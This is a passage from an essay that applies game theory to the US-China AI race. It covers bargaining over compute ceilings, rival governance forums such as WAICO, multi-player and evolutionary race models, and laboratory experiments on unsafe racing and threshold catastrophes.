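Suppose two states, a leader and a laggard, are considering two limits on computing power. One freezes each state at its current level, which preserves the leader's advantage. The other sets the same ceiling for both. The freeze is worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the laggard, while the equal ceiling is worth 4 to the leader and 6 to the laggard. If they fail to agree, each gets 2. The leader's payoff comes first in the table.

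| | Laggard backs the freeze | Laggard backs the equal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Leader backs the freeze | 6, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Leader backs the equal ceiling | 2, 2 | 4, 6 |

The game has two equilibria in which the states agree, one for each pact. If both back the freeze, the laggard would prefer the equal ceiling, but switching alone would lower its payoff from 4 to 2.

Each side gains 2 if it can make the other give way. It does better to insist on its favourite pact if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of yielding. There is also an equilibrium in which neither can predict the other and each insists two-thirds of the time. They then fail to agree five times in nine, and each gets 3.3 on average, which is less than it would get from the pact it likes less.

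A side payment can remove the disagreement over which pact to choose. If the state that gets its favourite pact pays the other 1, both end up with 5 under either pact. But they still have to agree on the size of the payment. The laggard could demand 2 for accepting the freeze, which would leave it with 6 and the leader with 4.

The outcome also depends on what each state gets without a pact. If the leader would get 5, it would refuse the equal ceiling, and the laggard would have to choose between the freeze and no pact. If the leader would get 7, it would refuse both pacts. This is one way to understand why Krasner's strong states saw no need for a regime.

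### Holding out and keeping the deal

Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* models both the contest over terms and the problem of cheating. In the first phase, each state decides how long to hold out, and the first to give way accepts the other's preferred deal. In the second, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under that deal. When states expect to deal with each other far into the future, the agreement is easier to enforce, but they can also have more reason to hold out for better terms, which delays agreement.

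Suppose the payoffs above arrive every year. A state that cheats gets 8 for one year before its rival responds, and then both get 2 every year after that. A state that holds out for a year gets 2 less that year than if it had given way at once, but it gets 2 more in every later year if its rival then yields. The table shows how both problems depend on the chance that the game continues each year. The even pact is either of the two pacts with a yearly side payment of 1.

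| Chance of another year | Does an uneven pact (6 and 4) hold? | Does an even pact (5 and 5) hold? | When is it worth holding out for a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Yes | Yes | If the rival's chance of yielding is above 5% |
| 90% | Yes | Yes | If it is above 11% |
| 70% | Yes | Yes | If it is above 43% |
| 60% | No | Yes | Never, since no uneven pact would last |
| 40% | No | No | Never, since no pact would last |

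The uneven pact fails first because the state that gets only 4 has less to lose by cheating. At 60 percent, neither side can expect a pact that gives it 6 to last, so both may as well accept the even one. If AGI's arrival would end the game, a somewhat earlier arrival could therefore make agreement easier, but a much earlier one would make agreement impossible to enforce.

Fearon also calculates how long a standoff might last. If neither side gives way at once, his formula gives an average delay of five years in this example when both discount the future by 10 percent a year, and ten years when they discount it by 5 percent. Neither state gains from the standoff on average, because the losses from waiting cancel out the gains from winning.

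Fear of catastrophe shortens the delay. If each state valued having no deal at −8 instead of 2, the average wait at a 10 percent discount rate would fall from five years to ten months. But a state is in a stronger bargaining position if it is less afraid than its rival. When each state knows only how much it would itself lose by going without a deal, the one that would lose less holds out longer and gets the terms it prefers.

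The assumption that only two deals are possible matters. Fearon concedes that if states can propose any compromise and know each other's payoffs, they usually agree immediately in such models. Long delays can return when each state is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because states wait to show that they don't need one urgently.

### Evidence from trade and the Cold War

In world trade talks, governments bargained hard because they expected to be bound by the result, which fits Fearon's account fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, they made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

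Fearon reads the early Cold War arms race the same way. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output forever, and that America's bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had concluded that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could get, which would make the game a deadlock. Fearon thinks Dulles saw the race as costly but expected better terms later.

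The same doubt applies to Trump's refusal to slow down. A president who wants no agreement and one who is waiting for a better offer would both say that America is ahead and should stay there, but only the second would have terms he would accept. Each side may also expect its position to improve with time, which would give both a reason to wait. Amodei believes that limits on chip sales and better security could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, according to Kumari. Chinese developers have learned to do more with fewer chips. According to one measurement firm's data, some of their models can handle about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks at a fifth of the cost of American models.

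Fearon admits that successful negotiations are a biased sample. If governments think no deal could be enforced, they won't bargain seriously, so researchers who study negotiations will find little fear of cheating. Such governments may still sign vague declarations for political reasons. In a contrary case, Drezner (2000) found that enforcement difficulties, not bargaining problems, undermine economic sanctions imposed jointly by several countries.

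### Which forum, or any forum?

Disputes over AI governance since 2025 look like contests over whose rules will prevail, but in some of them one side may want no common rules.

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which includes exporting American chips, models and standards to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. A few days later, China announced its own plan at a conference (American National Standards Institute, *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance*, 2025). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good". China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference.

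Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia, 10 African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the official account from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the body follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims at AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. It mentions no limit on any country's models. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese official, had said the organisation would begin with technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

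WAICO's relation to the UN is a mild dispute over forums. Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) describes WAICO as independent of the UN system. Chinese officials call it a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they say should remain the main channel (Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*). A country can easily belong to both while they only publish guidelines. Belonging to both would become harder if each began to certify models, because a developer might then have to pass two incompatible tests.

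The United States has a more basic disagreement with the UN, because it objects to having a global rule-maker for AI, whoever writes the rules. In August 2025, the General Assembly set up an international scientific panel to assess evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments to discuss it. Neither can bind a state. The following month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. There might still be an underlying coordination problem if the United States would accept a body in which it had more influence. Its May 2026 agreement to hold talks with Beijing shows that it does not object to every forum.

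Drexel (2026) argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that the power that designs politically workable controls will gain from them, and that the United States is better placed than China to design them but is wasting the opportunity. His main example is an American-led declaration on the military use of AI. This is a good argument for writing rules, but it also gives the other side a reason to be wary of signing them.

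The United States and China would probably each reject the other's rules on political values. Drexel reports that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". A US government would surely prefer having no common standard to adopting that one. China's 2026 plan on AI ethics avoids the problem by asking countries to act in light of their national conditions, according to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026). Governments can easily agree to this because each keeps its own rules.

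The European Union's AI Act involves both kinds of dispute. It applies to foreign developers that sell in the EU and requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that has to report such risks in several countries would rather use one format everywhere, and governments that all require reports could agree on one. But the Trump administration has criticised European rules as a burden on American companies, and a common format won't settle the dispute where the administration wants no requirement. The EU can still act without US agreement by making compliance a condition of access to its large market, which Krasner would call a use of power.

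### Who gets a say

Kumari warns that other countries may have to live within systems shaped by decisions they did not make. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University denies that cooperation between China and the United States is meant to create a "G2", a joint leadership of the two powers, but says that no framework can be effective without both of them.

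Many smaller states probably face a coordination problem. If accidents and misuse cross borders, these states may prefer rules written in Washington or Beijing to no rules, while wanting a larger part in writing them. But they have little to withhold in bargaining. Fearon notes that when many states negotiate, one that holds out risks being left behind. France and Germany used this against Britain in the 1980s by threatening to create a free trade area without it. The threat works less well against a state whose participation is essential. WAICO's members can write ethical guidelines without the United States, but they need its participation to slow American AI development.

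That may explain why smaller states value bodies where each government has a formal voice. In the 1970s, developing countries pressed for international economic rules that would let states, rather than markets, decide outcomes. Krasner's earlier work, as Keohane describes it, traced this to their vulnerability. Countries that depend on foreign chips and models are in a similar position today.

### Ceilings, chips and benefits

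The actual gap in computing power between the United States and China is large. Kumari cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's computing power at 74 percent. A freeze at current levels would preserve that share. China can have at most the remaining 26 percent, so an equal ceiling at China's present level would require the United States to give up at least 65 percent of its capacity. A ceiling between the two countries' current levels would restrict only the United States and leave China free to catch up. The two sides would face the same choice if a treaty counted only the chips used to train the most advanced models.

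If both governments want a ceiling on computing, they face a coordination problem with a conflict over shares. It may be easier to solve than the figures suggest, because the ceiling would leave them free to improve their algorithms. Drexel says that Cold War limits on the number of weapons allowed the United States to pursue advantages in their quality at lower cost. Beijing and Washington might each expect their own efficient developers to gain under a ceiling. Both could then accept terms that at least one of them had misjudged, and the loser would later have a reason to renegotiate or cheat.

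Access to chips is harder to treat as a choice between two rules. China wants to buy advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* reports that Beijing regards the controls as an attempt to preserve American technological dominance. Without a wider agreement, relaxing the controls would only transfer an advantage from the United States to China. As part of a computing pact, however, access to chips could be the side payment that persuades the laggard to accept a freeze.

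Paying the laggard in chips could make the pact less safe for the leader, because the laggard would be stronger in a later race if the pact collapsed. Cash or medicines would give it little advantage in that race. Fearon distinguishes this "relative-gains problem" from ordinary bargaining. It blocks a deal only if states can't commit to not exploiting the power they gain, and can't divide the benefits without changing the balance of power. Both conditions are plausible for AI. A pact could reduce the danger by letting the laggard rent computing power in monitored data centres, since the owner could cut off the laggard's access.

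China has offered other countries a wider set of benefits. In July 2026, its government announced plans to increase the supply of high-quality data, improve access to computing power and promote open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presented WAICO as an answer to developing countries' calls to narrow the digital divide. The American export programme competes for some of the same customers.

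Drexel's account of an earlier contest over nuclear technology suggests that countries choosing between American and Chinese AI might gain from the rivalry. In 1953, President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology and prepared the way for the International Atomic Energy Agency. It improved America's reputation and pushed the Soviet Union into building reactors abroad at high cost. Countries choosing an AI supplier could likewise play the two against each other to get better terms. The suppliers would not have to agree on anything or slow down, and more customers would give both of them more money to spend on the race.

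## What models of two states and one choice leave out

In most of the models so far, two governments each choose either to restrain themselves or to race, and each knows what every outcome is worth to it. In reality, other countries can build advanced AI, companies set much of the pace, and there are many speeds between stopping and racing. Some of the models' conclusions hold up better than others when these complications are included.

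### More than two states

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with ice hockey. After one player suffered a terrible head injury, Newsweek reported that other players still would not choose to wear helmets, partly because many believed helmets would put them at a disadvantage. A rule that made everyone wear one would remove that disadvantage.

Schelling asked how large a group in a many-player dilemma has to be before its members gain by holding back together, even if everyone else races. Suppose five similar states each get 6 if they all hold back. A state that races gains 2.4 at the expense of the other four and adds 0.8 to a loss from catastrophe that all five bear.

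| States restraining | Payoff to each restrained state | Payoff to each racing state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | – |
| 4 | 4.6 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 3.4 |
| 0 | – | 2 |

Each state gains 1.6 by switching from restraint to racing, whatever the others do, so this is a five-state prisoner's dilemma. Yet if three states restrain while the other two race, each of the three gets 3.2, more than the 2 it would get if all five raced. If only two restrained, each would get 1.8, so at least three states must restrain together to do better than they would if everyone raced.

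A pact of three states can hold if the other two would go back to racing when one left, because the leaver's payoff would then fall from 3.2 to 2. A pact of four is harder to keep because, if one member left, the other three would still do better by keeping the pact, and the leaver's payoff would rise from 4.6 to 6.2. Partial membership may therefore be more stable than full membership, though it leaves two states racing.

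The effect of a third capable state on a pact between the United States and China depends on how the danger arises. If one state racing is enough to bring the full harm of a catastrophe, as in the RAND model, states gain from holding back only if all of them do, so one determined outsider ruins the pact. If each racing state adds to the danger, the two may still gain by holding back, especially if the outsider is too far behind to win.

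Roussel and colleagues defend their two-player model by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated, but they expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier for outsiders to join the race by giving them a model to build on. A limit on future training wouldn't remove copies already in circulation. But open models also give outsiders less reason to race, since they get much of the benefit without building anything. A two-state pact would probably need a rule on which models its members may release, though China might resist one. In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that Beijing was unlikely to reduce its support for open models, which bring it goodwill and influence abroad.

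*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models any number of states and private laboratories, with newcomers arriving at random. Shared work on safety becomes more valuable as more developers take part, and Young derives conditions under which all of them cooperate. But those conditions do not seem to depend on the number of developers or the arrival of newcomers. The proof also relies on a theorem for games in which everyone sees every move, although the model's audits catch only 80 percent of violations. The result is therefore weak evidence that a large group would keep cooperating. Young's practical proposal is more useful. A consortium would share model weights only among its members and give newcomers a way to join, so that joining might be worth more than racing from outside.

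### Companies as players

A company may face a different game from its government because it bears less of the damage. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted the losses to society as well as their own lost profits.

In the RAND example with g = 2.4, a government that counts the harm to all its citizens might set c at 4, which makes the game a stag hunt, while its leading company might set c at 1, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Even if two such governments trusted each other completely, their companies could still race. The argument for a stag hunt between states holds only if each state can make its companies slow down.

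Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argued that the race to AGI was between American companies. If they were right, a two-state model has the wrong players, and an American law binding every American developer could achieve much of what a treaty would.

Two companies can begin to show restraint even when one is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader close to the safety threshold can slow down while its rival races to catch up, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. The leader does this only if it expects the rival to slow down after catching up. A leader far above the threshold keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting. In one example, slowing down against a rival that never does would lower the leader's payoff by less than 2 percent, but that is enough to make it race. This kind of restraint may be harder for governments than for companies, since the leading state would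 have to let its rival catch up.

### Races in which strategies spread by imitation

In evolutionary models, players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best move, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 developers that race one another in pairs.

Each race has many rounds. In each round, a safe developer gives up a small amount to take precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and, in the main example, moves at speed 1.5. Both earn a little every round, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. The more often a developer skips precautions, the more likely it is to suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. A developer may always be safe, never be safe, or start out safe and then copy its opponent's last move.

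If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. The results then depend on the risk of disaster for a developer that never takes precautions.

| Risk of disaster | What spreads | What earns developers more on average | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe development | Unsafe development | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe development | Safe development | Helpful |
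| Above 78% | Safe development | Safe development | Little or none |

When every developer is unsafe, races finish 1.5 times as fast as when every developer is safe, so developers earn 1.5 times as much per round before disasters. Safety is better for the group only if disasters destroy more than a third of those earnings. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize when it races a safe one. If developers meet safe and unsafe rivals equally often, an unsafe developer earns 4.5 times as much per round as a safe one before disasters, so safety spreads only if the risk of disaster exceeds 78 percent.

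In a short race, copying an opponent's last move makes no difference, because the copier is already behind by the time it responds. The same strategy often sustains cooperation in repeated games. In a very long race, what developers earn along the way matters more and safe strategies spread, sometimes so widely that developers would earn more on average if they took more risks. Regulation helps under a wider range of conditions when there are more than two developers, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe one, which then wins.

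Developers could also punish one another for unsafe development. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that slow down an unsafe rival but also slow themselves. If the punishment brings both to a halt, safe development spreads throughout the middle range of risk, even though the punisher loses as much speed as its target. When the risk is low, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher little does harm, because it suppresses fast development that would have been beneficial.

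Rewards that speed up safe developers avoid this harm but usually do less to reduce unsafe development. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) explores another option, in which developers can promise each other to act safely and are punished if they break the promise.

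These results apply better to products that companies release repeatedly than to AGI, which may arrive only once and leave nobody to imitate the survivors. The average earnings in the table also exclude the public's gains and losses. In the simulations, a disaster never costs a developer more than it has earned. If it cost twice as much, the two thresholds would halve, to 17 and 39 percent, and risks that seemed worth taking would call for regulation. States would slow a rival through measures such as chip controls or sabotage, and the simulations leave out the risk that these could lead to war.

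The main conclusion that still holds is that a safety rule can help or harm, depending on the level of risk and the length of the race. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race, which need not be true. For example, the proposed Windfall Clause would share out extraordinary profits from AI.

### Speeds between racing and stopping

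A model with only two speeds, restraint and racing, can miss a dilemma. In the earlier example, two states each get 6 from mutual restraint. If racing gains a state 2.4 but adds 3 to each state's catastrophe cost, a state loses 0.6 by racing whatever the other does. The game is then harmony, and no treaty seems necessary.

Suppose each state can also choose a small speed-up, which gains it 1.2 and adds only 0.5 to the shared cost. This is the best move whatever the rival does, because it is worth 0.7 more than restraint. Both states therefore take it, their gains cancel out, and the added cost leaves each with 5 instead of 6. Great danger still deters reckless racing without a treaty, but the states need one to prevent the small speed-up.

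Roussel and colleagues expect a middle option, in which a state keeps developing AI but pays more attention to safety, to be rational only in a narrow range of cases. Safety research could give states more options by allowing faster progress at the same risk, but it doesn't guarantee restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if the danger grows steadily as the gap between capabilities and safety widens, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can.

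States could also limit only some capabilities, such as AI systems' ability to do AI research on their own. In the RAND model with g = 2.4 and c = 1, a limit on all development is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose one capability accounts for a quarter of the advantage and three-quarters of the danger. If the limit covers only that capability, a state that breaks it gains 0.6 from the advantage and loses 0.75 from the danger, so the limit is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 80 percent. This works only if states can limit the dangerous capability without limiting the profitable ones. That may be hard for AI research, since a model that is good at ordinary programming is probably useful for AI research too.

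### More than one contest

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, questions whether the United States and China are competing for a single prize. His Foreign Affairs article *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the two countries are on different paths and compete in several areas, including the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the spread of each country's technology and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area doesn't automatically bring a lead in another. American companies control most of the world's AI computing power, but China could lead in applying AI to machines and in selling cheaper models abroad. Kahl expects an "asymmetric" division between two AI powers rather than a decisive victory.

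In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre identify at least five races, including races to bring AI into the economy and into national security organisations.

If Kahl is right, the gain from racing could be much smaller. Suppose the prize of 8 is split between two contests worth 4 each, and each state has a 90 percent chance of winning one and a 10 percent chance of winning the other. If racing adds 5 percentage points to a state's chances in both, the state gains 0.4 instead of 2.4. With c = 1, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 40 percent.

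This reasoning fails if the contest for the best models decides the other contests. An AGI that could do most human work might design better robots and run factories more cheaply, so the state that had it could catch up everywhere else. Kahl's argument is therefore stronger for AI that resembles today's than for the sudden superintelligence that many advocates of racing expect. Even if no single contest decides the rest, two states could gain from cutting safeguards in the area that each cares about most.

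Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, saying the contest with China "isn't worth running". If that is true whatever China does, the game is harmony for the United States.

### Guessing at the payoffs

Leaders can only guess at the payoffs. Han and colleagues connect this to the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is widely used.

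A government can still use the models when it is uncertain about c. If it thinks c is equally likely to be 1 or 4, it can use the average, 2.5. With g = 2.4, the game is then barely a stag hunt, and the government needs to be 96 percent sure that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. A slightly different guess could change its choice. The result also assumes that leaders reason this way. Katzke and Futerman's case for a trust dilemma likewise assumes that states are rational and understand what superintelligence would mean, and a government that dismisses the danger won't hold back because of it.

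A government's aims can also change. Roussel and colleagues point out that a ruling party is playing its own domestic game to stay in power, and may make short-term choices that conflict with the country's long-term interest. The United States, for example, holds a presidential election every four years. They also argue that states increasingly fear losing control of AI, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as evidence. But Arbel and Tokson note that Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office.

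Such reversals raise the trust an agreement needs. Suppose Beijing is 85 percent sure that the current American government would keep a pact, but sees a 30 percent chance that the next one will abandon it before AGI arrives. Its overall confidence that the United States will keep the pact is just under 60 percent, too low to justify cooperating in the stag hunt with c = 4.

### Choosing payoffs to fit the conclusion

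An old objection to using game theory in politics is that analysts can choose payoffs to produce whatever game they already believe in. The RAND model shows how easy this would be. With the earlier inputs but a catastrophe cost of 2, g is 2.4 if coming second is worth 2, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If coming second is worth 4, g is 1.8 and the game is a stag hunt. Neither value for coming second was measured, and an analyst who reported only one could present either game as a finding.

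The usual reply is that models are useful because they show which belief a conclusion depends on. In this example, the game changes when coming second is worth about 3.3. Two analysts who agree on everything else can therefore argue about how badly off the loser would be, rather than whether states are selfish or trusting. That question is still hard, but evidence about how quickly rivals have copied past advances, or whether a nuclear deterrent would survive AGI, can help answer it.

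This reply defends models better than the labels people take from them. It works only if analysts state their inputs and how much each could change without changing the answer. A commentator who simply calls the race a prisoner's dilemma has done neither, so a reader who disagrees has no particular number to dispute.

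## Experiments and role-play: how people act in these games

Models show what players would do if they understood their payoffs and chose accordingly. Real people may not do this, so researchers have also watched them play. In laboratory experiments, researchers set the payoffs, so they know which game the participants are in, while in role-play the participants decide for themselves what their country or company wants.

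### An AI race for small stakes

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 338 people recruited online. Each played a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

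An unsafe round also earned more points: 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for a safe round. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

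Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would act more safely when a winner's maximum chance of losing everything was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. But in both groups, 56 percent of choices from the second round on were unsafe. With the 90 percent maximum, a winner who was unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and 64 percent of its choices were unsafe. This difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it is weaker evidence because these participants played after the others had finished and 69 percent of them were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. The difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

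The payoffs help explain why a higher risk made so little difference. A single round is a deadlock, because T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. Over a whole race, the prize and the setback matter much more. The table gives the average points for players who are always safe or always unsafe over nine rounds, the expected length of a race.

| Outcome for the player | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
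|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe against a safe rival (T) | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an unsafe rival (S) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe (P) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

If these were the only two strategies, a player would need to be 68 percent sure that the rival would play safe before choosing to do the same when the maximum risk is 60 percent, but only 3 percent sure when it is 90 percent. Safe play should therefore have been much more common in the 90 percent group.

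But players could also mix safe and unsafe rounds. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and a player is unsafe in one of nine rounds, against a rival who is always safe. The player wins with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and gets 99 points on average instead of the 59 from always being safe. If both are unsafe in the same single round, each gets 54. The choice between one unsafe round and none is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like the small speed-up in the earlier example with three speeds. Some players may have seen this, while others may have paid little attention to the odds.

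The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did. After a rival's unsafe round, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high as after a safe one. Players who began with an unsafe round were also somewhat more likely to be unsafe later. Players' attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices. The pattern resembles the copying strategies that sustain cooperation in repeated games, and here copying could spread unsafe play as easily as safe play. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one player's move caused the other's.

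Despite its title, the paper offers only weak evidence for the prediction of some contest models that players who are behind take greater risks. When both players had acted safely in the previous round, the one who was ahead was less likely to act unsafely, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. When both had acted unsafely, the estimates imply that the player ahead was, if anything, more likely to do so again.

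The danger in this experiment was also private, in that a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A player who was always safe could lose the race but never suffer a disaster, a protection that restraint doesn't give a state in the RAND model. But people who would hesitate to endanger someone else had no such reason to hold back. The first difference discourages racing and the second encourages it, so we can't infer from the experiment how often people would race if the catastrophe were shared.

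### A shared catastrophe with a threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to buy up to 20 chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding. The researchers didn't tell them that the experiment was about the climate.

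A known threshold makes this a stag hunt with ten players. If nine students buy 15 chips each, the tenth does better by also buying 15, which completes the 150. Those chips cost €6 and return €0.75, while buying none would bring on the €15 loss. If the other nine buy nothing, the tenth can't reach 150 alone and should also buy nothing. Both outcomes are equilibria, and everyone prefers the one in which they all buy.

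Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Once the group has 100 chips, each further chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. This is worth €0.15 to each student, or €0.20 with the usual €0.05 return. An expensive chip costs €1, so no student gains by buying one, even though it would bring the group €2 in total. Without expensive chips the group can't get beyond 100, and below that number a cheap chip costs its buyer €0.10 and returns €0.05. The uncertainty has therefore turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each student does best by buying nothing and all ten lose €15.

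Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each.

| What the students didn't know | Average proposal (chips) | Average purchase by the group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups avoided catastrophe |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149 | 156 | All 10 avoided it |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 166 | 77 | Catastrophe certain in 9 groups, 93% likely in 1 |
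| Both | 167 | 80 | Catastrophe certain in 7 groups, 80 to 91% likely in 3 |

Behaviour changed almost as sharply as the theory predicts. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed to buy more chips than groups that did, but bought about half as many. Among students who knew the threshold, 98 percent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, while about four in five of those who didn't know it bought fewer. Talking helped only when the students also had a reason to keep their word, which fits Stein's distinction between coordination and collaboration.

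When the threshold was unknown, over a third of the students were more generous than the theory predicted. They bought exactly ten chips, the cheap ones, when they could have kept their money, but this was far too little to prevent the catastrophe. When the threshold was known, two groups still failed, and in each a single student bought many fewer chips than promised.

A little uncertainty about the threshold does no harm, but uncertainty can make groups fail without being total. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction that groups succeed when the threshold is uncertain within a narrow range and fail when the range is wide, with a sharp dividing line. Participants' behaviour was "highly sensitive" to uncertainty around that line. With the payoffs of the 2012 experiment, the line would be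 at a range of about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. Within a narrower range, each expensive chip reduces the buyer's own expected loss by at least the chip's price.

### Where danger begins in AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be, or how weak safeguards have to be, before a loss of control becomes likely. If researchers could identify that point, each state would have its own reason to stop short of it, provided the others did. Barrett, writing about climate treaties, says that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement." When the point is unknown, speeding up slightly adds only a little to the risk, and the state that does so gets the whole advantage but bears only part of the harm. An agreement would therefore need inspections and penalties.

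Research that only narrows the uncertainty may not be enough. Halving the range in the 2012 experiment, from 100 chips to 50, would raise the value of an expensive chip to its buyer from €0.20 to €0.35, still far below its price of €1. Behaviour should change only when the range becomes very narrow. Safety research could therefore progress for years without changing what governments do, and then change it quickly. The kind of uncertainty also matters. Groups that didn't know how large the loss would be did no worse than the others, which suggests that governments don't need to agree on how bad a catastrophe would be if they agree on where it starts.

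The comparison with AI is less discouraging for two states than for ten. In a group of ten that shares the harm equally, a member is tempted to take a risk even when the total harm is almost ten times its own gain. If only two states share the harm equally, neither is tempted once the total is more than twice its own gain. But the students knew the range and the odds, an advantage governments don't have. Groups do especially badly when they don't know the odds, though early signs that others are willing to contribute can help.

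### When the least careful player decides the outcome

In the threshold experiments, one student could buy extra chips to make up for another. But with AI, one reckless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe, however careful the rest are. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) describes a well-known experiment with this structure. Each player chose a level of effort, and the lowest level in the group determined how much everyone's effort was worth. Everyone did best if all chose the highest level, and no one could then gain by choosing less.

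Larger groups nevertheless soon fell to the lowest level, the only safe choice for a player who can't rely on the others. Players who kept the same partner did much better. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, concluded that players' doubts about what others would do appeared to drive such behaviour.

Small doubts about each partner add up as a group grows. Suppose each of a state's partners has a 95 percent chance of holding back, independently of the others. The chance that they all hold back is 95 percent with one partner, 63 percent with nine and 49 percent with 14. In a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 60 percent, the state should therefore hold back with nine partners but race with 14, even though it trusts each partner just as much.

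Racing is the "safe" choice in this kind of game, since a state that races doesn't depend on anyone else's restraint. The United States and China might therefore cooperate in a stag hunt where a larger group of capable states would fail. The players in the 1990 experiment also had to coordinate without talking, but governments can talk, and the students in Magdeburg showed how much that can help when everyone wants the same outcome.

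### Intelligence Rising

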